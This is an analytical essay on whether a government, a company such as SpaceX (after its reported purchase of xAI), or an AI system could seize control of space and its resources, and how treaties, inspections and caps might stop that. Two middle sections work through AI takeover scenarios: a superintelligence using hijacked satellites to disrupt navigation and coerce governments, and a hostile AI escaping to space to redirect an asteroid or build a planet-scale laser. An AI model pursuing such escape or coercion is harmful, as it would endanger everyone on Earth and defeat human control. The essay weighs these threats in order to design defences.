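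The US government relies heavily on SpaceX. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 larger national security missions and all five American missions carrying crew or cargo to the International Space Station. It also sells the government Starshield, a satellite network adapted from Starlink. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) lists Starshield's military uses as target tracking, reconnaissance and early missile warning, so a private company is moving into services that nuclear deterrence depends on.

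On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk also controlled. xAI makes the Grok models and had bought the social network X the year before. By the third quarter, AI was bringing in more revenue than Starlink. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports total revenue of $14.6 billion for the quarter and a plan to roughly double capital spending the next quarter, to $35–40 billion.

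On November 25 the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites, which would extend the AI business into orbit. According to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. If it had launched only half of the full million by the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day for the next two years. The FCC deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026), and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* mentions spectrum limits and safeguards against interference.

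The company told investors in June that it might start launching these satellites as early as 2028. In August Musk said it would start the following year, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). SpaceX also names asteroid mining and factories on the Moon and Mars as future markets, though it admits that several of these industries "do not exist today". It hopes eventually to reach "Kardashev Type II status", which means using a star's entire energy output. Its goal of launching a million tons a year is about 135 times everything it had launched up to March.

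One person, Musk, largely controls all of this because he holds most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. He has already influenced a war. By his own account, he refused a request in 2022 to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships. In June 2025, after President Trump threatened his companies' government contracts, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft NASA needed to carry its astronauts. SpaceX also needed the contracts, and Musk backed down within hours.

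### Could one company outgrow the world?

At the end of a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson considers whether a company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get ahead by being the first to have AI do its research, then use that lead to attract investors and buy most of the world's computing power. It could also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive work, measured by quality.

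Thinking alone doesn't produce steel or robots, so the company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. Davidson puts the rest of the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy even at $1 trillion a year. The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines, and do it before a rival developed equally good AI. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it ends up with

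$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

SpaceX's capital spending for 2026 will come to about $85 billion if the fourth quarter goes to plan. The table shows how long either sum would take to reach $400 trillion:

| Doubling time | Starting from $1 trillion | Starting from $85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 3 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 12 years |

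Starting with 12 times as much money saves fewer than four doublings, so the doubling time matters much more than the starting amount. The table also assumes that the rest of the world does not change, which is reasonable over nine months but not over nine years.

Davidson originally did not expect monthly doubling and called the whole scenario plausible but unlikely. He took it more seriously after he began to find faster doubling more plausible. He also thinks it would be easier for a company than for a country to keep its technology from spreading, because a company can refuse sales that would help others catch up.

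SpaceX is far from taking the first step. To gain a monopoly, it would have to shut out Anthropic, a rival AI developer, but in May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 AI chips for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also depends on other companies for its chips and has no long-term contracts to buy them. It hopes to make some itself through Terafab, a project with Tesla and Intel, but either company is free to leave.

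Space would give such a company unclaimed sunlight and materials, but nine months is too short to make much use of them, since just reaching an asteroid can take years. The company's early growth would have to happen almost entirely on Earth, or possibly on the Moon, and it would use space afterwards to make its lead permanent.

### What a government could do about it

SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch. After several Starship test flights, the FAA required the company to investigate what had gone wrong before the rocket could fly again. In January 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised another 7,500 Starlink satellites, bringing the total to 15,000, but put off deciding on any more. Foreign governments can also restrict Starlink, which needs permission in each country where it sells internet access. But some licensing rules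 give SpaceX a reason to build faster, such as the FCC's deadlines for the orbital data centres.

A government can also take its business elsewhere, but only if another company can do the work. The threat of leaving is getting weaker as SpaceX finds other large customers. At the full rate, the Anthropic deal is worth $3.75 billion every three months, equal to about one-fourth of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

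Liability is a weaker check. Under a 1972 convention, the United States must compensate other countries for damage on the ground from American launches, even when a private company owns the rocket. This gives the government a reason to supervise SpaceX, but it does not stop a company from growing without causing damage.

Finally, a government could seize the company. The United States took over its railways in 1917, during the First World War, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. SpaceX would be an easy target, since its main factories and launch sites are in the United States. That could change if AI systems did most of its engineering and obeyed only its owners, because the government might then get the buildings but not the expertise. Seizure would also give the rockets, satellites and AI to whoever ran the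 government, which might be as dangerous as leaving them with the company.

At present, the American government could stop SpaceX if it were determined to, but doing so would disrupt US military launches and weaken a company that gives the United States a lead over China. Davidson expects a company in this position to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases and try to make the government too dependent on it to act. The government's best chance to stop such a company is therefore before the company controls most of the advanced AI.

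### An AI that controlled only satellites

In 2026 Jordan Stone asked whether a superintelligence that controlled satellites and almost nothing else could cause disruption, coerce people or gain lasting control. In Stone's scenario, the AI acts for itself or for a small group of people. It controls several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites but no hardened military ones. It can send messages and trade shares online, but it has no robots, factories or human agents.

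Stone concluded that disruption would be easy. Aircraft, ships and mobile phone networks use satellite navigation or timing signals, so losing those signals would cause widespread trouble for days or weeks. The AI could also offer to restore services in return for concessions, or use satellite images to learn what governments wanted to hide. But the best commercial images show nothing smaller than about 30 cm, and even 500 imaging satellites would pass over a given place on the equator only about every six hours.

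The AI might briefly control what people heard in places that depend on satellite television, such as some Pacific islands. It would have much less influence over the most powerful countries, because less than 5 percent of the world's communications go through satellites.

Stone rules out durable control mainly because systems on the ground have backups and satellites can't easily be replaced. Atomic clocks can provide accurate time for days or months without satellite signals, and the United States is keeping 589 radio beacons for aircraft. If the AI used satellites for coercion, it would also reveal which ones it controlled. Their owners could then cut off the AI's access or a military could shoot them down, leaving the AI with fewer satellites while governments repaired their systems.

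Stone estimates that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of Covid-19. That is probably too low. Stone also cites a British estimate of £7.64 billion for a week without satellite navigation, which is about £1.1 billion a day in an economy one eighth the size. A proportional loss in the United States would be close to the daily cost of the pandemic. Even a disruption that expensive wouldn't give the AI lasting control.

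The backups also have to exist when people need them. The United States has shut down 212 of its beacons, and a 2020 order to develop timing systems that don't need GPS has had limited results. Stone thinks satellites would be more dangerous combined with other weapons or sources of influence than alone.

People might also give an AI control over satellites. Starlink's software already makes more than 1,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres a day. Stone expects operators to hand over decisions in space to AI earlier than in other industries, partly because people can't easily supervise machines so far away. Operators might be slow to take back control from a system they had come to rely on.

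### An AI that built industry beyond human reach

The AI in Stone's scenario can't build anything, which is why its position only gets worse. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a forum post, considers a hostile AI that can build. The argument has four premises:

1. Several superintelligences exist, and none has taken control.
2. The ones defending humanity obey institutions that don't settle space.
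3. A hostile one escapes into space.
4. It can use the resources there to build a weapon powerful enough to defeat everyone on Earth.

The hostile AI might direct a large asteroid at the Earth or build a laser with a beam wider than the planet. The post concludes that the defenders must use enough of space's resources to defeat any weapon anyone could build from the rest. Taken literally, this could require them to industrialise much of the solar system, which Deudney wants to avoid.

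The second premise already looks doubtful, since SpaceX wants to mine asteroids and build factories on the Moon, although a mining company would not necessarily defend anyone. The third is harder to meet than it sounds, because an AI that copied itself to a satellite would still need self-copying machines, which don't exist yet. Once they do, a single launch might be enough, since Metzger's most ambitious lunar plan needed only 41 tons of equipment, less than half of a Starship's planned load.

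The laser would take many years to build. It would have to deliver about 1.7 × 10^17 watts to double the sunlight reaching the Earth, which would make the planet uninhabitable if it continued. If collectors near Mercury turned a third of their sunlight into electricity and the laser turned half of that into a beam, the collectors would have to cover about 110 million square km. If the AI started with one square km of collectors and doubled the area every eight months, it would need 27 doublings, or 18 years. The finished array would be nearly as large as the Earth's disc, so defenders could see it and attack it long before it was finished.

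A participant in the discussion objected that such structures are fragile, and the post's author replied that the AI could build farther from the Sun. But a collector at Jupiter's distance receives about 1/180 as much sunlight as one at Mercury's. In the Mercury model, that would lengthen the doubling time from eight months to about three years, although rock is much easier to lift from an asteroid than from a planet. An AI with fusion power could avoid much of this delay.

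Redirecting an asteroid toward Earth is a more serious threat because it requires much less industry. If the AI acted ten years before impact, it might need to change the speed of a 1.5 km asteroid by only 0.6 metres per second, by throwing off about 900,000 tons of its rock at 3 km per second. A 100-megawatt launcher could do this in about 15 months. Defenders who noticed early could make the asteroid miss with a much smaller push, but they would need a deflector ready and might face several asteroids at once.

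The argument therefore gives defenders a good reason to watch the solar system and be able to reach distant objects quickly. But they could also win by stopping a hostile AI while its industry was small, so the argument doesn't establish that they have to settle space first.

### What a state, a company and an AI would each need

| | What it would need | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | A large lead in AI and industry, and a way to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons | Rival states, allies that stop cooperating, or its own courts and voters |
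| **Company** | A monopoly on advanced AI, machines that double in about a month, and a government that lets it grow | Its own government, chip suppliers or foreign states |
| **AI system** | Factories that need no people, a way to launch them, and years without effective opposition | Satellite operators, whoever controls the launch sites, or other AI systems |

A state faces the fewest obstacles because it already has armed forces and can take over companies on its territory. A company is more vulnerable until it can resist its own government. An AI without human allies starts in the weakest position, but it could become very hard to stop if its factories survived long enough.

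A company, an AI system and a government would probably depend on one another. An AI would need someone's rocket, a company would need a government's tolerance, and the American government already needs SpaceX's rockets. The greatest danger might therefore come from a small group that ran a leading company, commanded its AI and had the government's protection. That group would have little to fear from regulators at home, but it would still face foreign states with nuclear weapons.

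## Could law and agreements keep space from being seized?

A group protected by its own government might still have to answer to international law. But a power could take most of the steps needed to dominate space without clearly breaking any existing rule.

| Action | Under present law |
|---|---|
| Declaring an asteroid national territory | Illegal |
| Building a military base on the Moon or Mercury | Illegal |
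| Shooting down another country's peaceful rocket | Illegal under the UN Charter, except in self-defence |
| Mining an asteroid and selling the metal | Disputed, though several countries allow it |
| Keeping others away from a mine | Disputed |
| Surrounding the Sun with collectors | Probably legal at first, with no agreed limit |
| Putting conventional interceptors in orbit | Legal |

No institution can reliably enforce even the clear prohibitions. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries accept its authority. The United States, Russia and China, the countries most able to seize anything in space, can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

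### Is mining a form of appropriation?

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids national appropriation by "use or occupation", and lawyers disagree about whether digging up ore counts. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing, since a crew owns the fish it catches even though no country owns the high seas. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* makes a similar comparison to the right of capture, under which whoever takes hold of a loose resource owns it. Its example is a 2023 NASA contract with TransAstra for an inflatable bag that can close around an object in space. The fishing comparison works less well for a small asteroid that a company mines completely, because the asteroid can't recover as fish stocks can.

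In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell whatever they extract in space. In the same law, it disclaimed sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Governments already treat lunar samples as property, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few grains of Moon soil from a Soviet mission without causing a legal crisis. This is a reasonable precedent for owning small samples, but it settles little about who can own a whole asteroid.

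The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system the common heritage of mankind. Its members promised that when mining was about to become feasible, they would set up an international system for sharing the benefits. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and none of the three largest space powers does.

The United States then built support for its own interpretation outside the UN. In 2020, NASA and seven other space agencies signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles (Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy, *The Artemis Accords*, 2023). Dozens of countries have joined since. The accords aren't binding, but their signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

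The accords also introduced safety zones. A country announces an area around its operation where others' activities could cause harmful interference, and other signatories agree to coordinate with it before they enter. This is useful because a rocket landing on the airless Moon can blast dust into a neighbour's equipment at great speed. Each zone is meant to be temporary and to respect everyone's right of access. But a mine that runs for 50 years could keep its zone that long, and if the mine sits on one of the few good sites at the lunar poles, other countries may find the zone hard to distinguish from territory.

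Russia has criticised the national mining laws. At a meeting in April 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, it argued for keeping legal questions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where decisions need every member's agreement. China has also stayed out of the accords. 80,000 Hours notes that the two countries have their own governance framework for the lunar base they plan to build together. Both expect to use local materials, so they probably object less to mining than to the United States and its partners writing the rules.

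### Collectors around the Sun

Suppose a company mines a few asteroids, turns them into solar collectors and puts the collectors into orbit around the Sun. It claims no territory, and its home government approves of everything it does.

At first the company would probably be within the law. Its collectors never stay in one place, and sunlight isn't a celestial body that anyone could annex. Launching an object into space doesn't affect who owns it, and a court would probably apply the same principle to collectors built in space. The company's home government has authorised it, as Article VI requires.

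The legal case against the company would get stronger as the swarm grew, with no clear point at which the project became illegal. Under Article I, all states are free to use outer space on a basis of equality, and its use must benefit all countries. A company that took 99 percent of the Sun's light would leave almost nothing for anyone else, and lawyers could plausibly call that appropriation by means of use. They would have a much weaker case against a company that took a thousandth of the light, even though it would already have billions of times more power than everyone on Earth uses.

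Other countries might complain sooner about the shade, because a swarm that covered 1 percent of the Sun would dim the Earth by about 1 percent on average, unless its owner left gaps. The planet would absorb about 2.4 watts per square metre less heat, a cooling effect nearly two-thirds as large as the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Governments could demand consultations under Article IX and seek compensation for damage, but neither would oblige the company to stop.

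New UN rules may not help either. In July 2025 Freeland and Ahmed, who lead the UN working group on space resources, circulated an *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. Under the draft, states would publish the nature and location of their mining, consider the interests of countries that can't yet take part, and restore mined areas as far as practicable. Anyone dismantling Mercury would have difficulty meeting that last duty. One member also proposed that states consider an international body to ensure compliance.

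But the draft's definition of space resources excluded "satellite orbits, radio spectrum, solar energy" in a passage that was still in brackets because members had not agreed on it. If that wording survives, the principles will cover the metal in a solar collector but not the sunlight it collects. The rules for the deep seabed have a comparable gap because they cover only minerals. Negotiators could close this gap by deleting a few words, which would be far easier now than after someone has invested a trillion dollars in collectors.

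### Diplomacy in 2026

The working group is trying to finish by 2027. In April it decided to hold up to six extra meetings, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. It published a tidier draft for the first of these, on September 24. Ünüvar (2026), a space lawyer at the University of Exeter, writes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the principles are non-binding but may become the foundation of international law on the subject.

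The hardest disagreements are over a claim the Artemis Accords also make, that extracting space resources does not inherently constitute national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists a sentence making this claim as one on which members had no common understanding. If COPUOS adopted the sentence, Russia and China would be accepting the central legal claim of accords they have refused to sign.

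Even minor wording has caused disputes. In February 2026 the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations". According to the Secure World Foundation, China and several other delegations resisted, and the committee couldn't agree on an alternative at its next session. It still made modest progress on other subjects.

Talks on space weapons have gone worse. Delegations left Geneva in December after a second year of UN negotiations that achieved very little, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). West said the opposing sides seemed to be living in two different worlds. The main success of recent years is a narrower promise by several countries, including the United States, not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Other countries can check that promise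 easily, because a destructive test leaves debris that radar can track.

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help if one country's software misread the other's satellite, provided officials had time to use it.

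Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. After returning from the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026). He listed this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026).

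Applying it to orbit would be difficult, because outside observers can't tell whether a person or a program ordered a satellite to fire, and a missile interceptor may have only seconds to launch. Wider UN talks on autonomous weapons ended the same week with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nothing the two governments have announced about AI deals with who may use the Sun or the asteroids.

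### Why governments might build up strength before a treaty

Governments may have a reason to prepare for conflict in space even if they expect to sign a treaty against it. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026) explain this with a mathematical model in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*. They start from the age of the East India Company, which at one point had more than 260,000 soldiers. In that era, governments licensed private ships to seize rivals' cargo, and they didn't ban the practice until 1856.

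In the model, two countries each have one space company, and the companies could fight over resources worth c. Each government first promises to pay part of the cost of its company's "gunships", meaning any means of taking resources from a competitor. The governments then negotiate a treaty that bans gunships and divides the resources. If they failed to agree, the companies would build g and g* gunships, and the first company's chance of winning would be g/(g + g*).

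Neither government will accept less from a treaty than it expects from a fight. Its share is therefore what it would get from fighting, after paying for gunships, plus part of what both sides save by keeping the peace. The first country's share of the resources, φ, is

φ = g/(g + g*) + [αm* − (1 − α)m]/c

Here m and m* are the full costs of the two fleets, and α is the first country's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1.

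Take a simple case with resources worth 100 and equal bargaining strength, where each gunship costs country A half as much as country B. Without subsidies, A's company would win two-thirds of the time and spend about 22 on gunships, for an expected gain of 44. B's would win one-third of the time and also spend about 22, for a gain of 11. A treaty saves the combined 44 they would have spent. If they split this equally, A gets about 67 and B gets 33. The next table shows what happens if a government promises to pay half the cost of its company's gunships:

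| Who subsidises | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Only A | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| Only B | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Both | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, but when both subsidise, they end up with the shares they started with. Davies and colleagues prove more generally that an outcome in which neither side subsidises is never stable, and that a country with cheaper gunships gets more than half if its bargaining strength is at least equal to the other's. They conclude that a future treaty would probably favour today's leaders in space.

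The subsidies cost nothing in the model because the treaty takes effect before anyone builds a gunship, and everyone then obeys it. Real governments pay the subsidies first and negotiate for years, so the weapons already exist by the time the talks fail. The model also doesn't show why governments support space companies today. The United States pays SpaceX largely because it needs the launches.

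A government would gain little legal cover by arming a company instead of its own forces, although Davies and colleagues think private gunships would avoid a ban on military activity by governments anywhere in space. The "peaceful purposes" clause in Article IV applies only to celestial bodies, and Article VI makes governments responsible for their companies in any case.

The lesson about timing doesn't depend on that mistake. If A's cost advantage in the example grew from two to one to 80 to one, its share under a treaty would rise from 67 percent to about 99 percent. The weaker country should want to sign early, while the stronger one has a reason to wait if it is confident its lead will grow. Any proposal for governing space has to deal with this problem. Other countries also have to be able to see when somebody breaks the rules and punish the violator before it becomes too strong.

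### Limits on taking resources

MacAskill suggests in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that governments should agree on an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty that clearly outlaws "seizers keepers", where whoever seizes resources keeps them, or design a better system for dividing resources in case the present one breaks down. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, adds that countries could ban the use of resources above a certain quantity, or require international approval for it. These limits could start only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill offers these as ideas for further research and expects many to turn out badly.

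A trigger makes a limit easier to sign because the limit restricts no one today, but the trigger has to measure the right thing. Davies and colleagues cite an estimate that the commercial space industry was worth about $384 billion in 2022. That is already about 0.4 percent of world output, nearly all of it from services to people on Earth, so a boom in satellite internet could set off the trigger even if nobody was mining in space. The trigger could instead count only industry beyond Earth. If that industry doubled as fast as in Stone's scenario, it would grow from 1 percent of the size of Earth's economy to the same size as Earth's economy in about four years.

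A cap on the area of solar collectors would be simpler to monitor. Suppose the limit were 1,000 square km at Mercury's distance from the Sun, enough for about 3 trillion watts of useful power, or 15 percent of what humanity uses. A single round array of that area would be about 36 km across, and telescopes already find much smaller asteroids. A cloud of tiny collectors would be harder to measure, though it would still give off heat.

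Punishing a violator in time would be harder than detecting one. At Stone's pace, the violator's collectors would produce as much power as humanity now uses within two years of the breach, and a court case could easily take longer. Governments would have to agree on penalties beforehand and impose them as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach. Cutting off supplies of computer chips would work while the factories in space still needed them. After that, somebody might have to destroy the collectors. A breach of the cap would be visible, but governments could punish it in time only if the cap was low and the other powers could reach the collectors. The leading power might sign while it was still unsure of keeping its lead.

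MacAskill also proposes a clause that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only after inspectors had verified a scientific purpose. This is probably the easiest limit for a leader to accept. 80,000 Hours argues that governments care less about benefits centuries away, and might give them up to show they are willing to cooperate. But the clause would be hard to enforce. If a machine able to copy itself weighs only 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, inspectors could miss it inside a genuine scientific probe. Once a probe had left at 80 percent of light speed, other countries could punish the sender but would have little hope of stopping it.

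### Inspecting cargo before launch

Everything that goes to space now passes through a small number of launch sites, where inspectors could examine it. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles set a precedent for this kind of inspection. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray cargo leaving it, and Soviet inspectors did similar work in Utah.

Inspectors could probably detect a nuclear weapon by its radiation. They would find it harder to judge the purpose of a satellite that can refuel another spacecraft or ram it, or of a robot that could work in a single mine or help start a Dyson swarm. They could at least count robots, furnaces and chip-making machines, and notice when somebody shipped a complete set.

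The number of launches would also make inspection difficult. New START allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, while Musk's plan to launch a million tons a year would require about 18 Starship flights a day. Inspectors would need to work at the launch sites permanently.

If countries agreed to inspect cargo before launch, enforcement would be unusually quick, because the host government could stop a suspicious rocket on the ground. But inspections would work only if that government were willing to cooperate, and the United States would be reluctant to show Chinese inspectors its spy satellites. A limited agreement might cover only cargo going to the Moon or farther, which would exempt most secret satellites. Inspections could delay a seizure of space and give early warning of one, but they would stop working once factories in space could expand without new equipment from Earth.

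### Rules that expire

Nobody knows enough yet to write permanent rules for the solar system. MacAskill therefore wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless members renew them. The period could instead depend on how much computation AI systems have done, since AI might bring decades of change in a few years.

The model is Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join. The United States accepted less control over time. Its representative, the company Comsat, began with 61 percent of the ownership and votes, and the permanent agreement limited any member to 40 percent of the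 votes. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network.

Intelsat's members could renegotiate fairly because nobody had become overwhelmingly powerful in the meantime. An industry that doubled every year would be a million times larger after 20 years, and its owner would then have little reason to renew any limits. Davies and colleagues' model suggests that everyone would build up their strength before the renewal deadline.

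The default if members fail to agree would therefore matter as much as the expiry date. If the limits ended, the leader could get its way by refusing to negotiate. If a strict freeze on new collectors stayed in place until everyone approved its replacement, the leader would have to offer the others something. Such a freeze would make the agreement more useful but harder to reach. An expiry date doesn't reveal or punish cheating, so the agreement would also need a cap or inspections.

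### Sharing the Sun, and a bargain with China

Governments could also divide the Sun's energy among themselves before anyone collects much of it. The United States would get about 4 percent if shares were based on population and about a quarter if they were based on current economic output. Even 1 percent would be about 190 billion times the energy humanity uses today, so a small share would end any material shortage a country has now.

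MacAskill argues that this abundance favors sharing, because a guaranteed 80 percent of enormous resources is much better than an 80 percent chance of getting them all and a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. This is persuasive if a government mainly wants to be rich. A government that worries about what a rival could do with the other 20 percent might still gamble, and one that is almost sure to win has little reason to give away much.

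Shares would be easier to enforce than a ban, because each country would have its own collectors and could use the energy from them to resist a country that cheated. This works only if each country already controls collectors in orbit. If one country built everything first and promised to hand over a tenth later, the others could not make it keep its promise. It could instead hand over every tenth collector as soon as that collector was finished, along with the codes and equipment to run it.

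Shares in space could form part of a wider bargain with China. MacAskill imagines that China might let the United States alone go through the period when AI rapidly improves itself. In return, the United States would promise to share power and benefits afterwards and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Both countries could check compliance partly by tracking AI chips and researchers. The agreement could specify that China's benefits include a share of the Sun and the right to launch its own rockets.

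China would immediately give up its chance to compete, but most of its reward would come later, from a country that might by then be too powerful to punish for withholding it. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a later president might abandon a less formal deal. The two governments haven't even explained how Bessent's much simpler agreement would work, and a 2011 US law prevents NASA from working directly with China without special clearance.

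China would have more reason to accept an agreement if it received something it could keep without American goodwill. For example, the United States might limit its interceptors while China built enough rockets and collectors to defend its share. But the United States would then give up part of the lead that had led China to negotiate.
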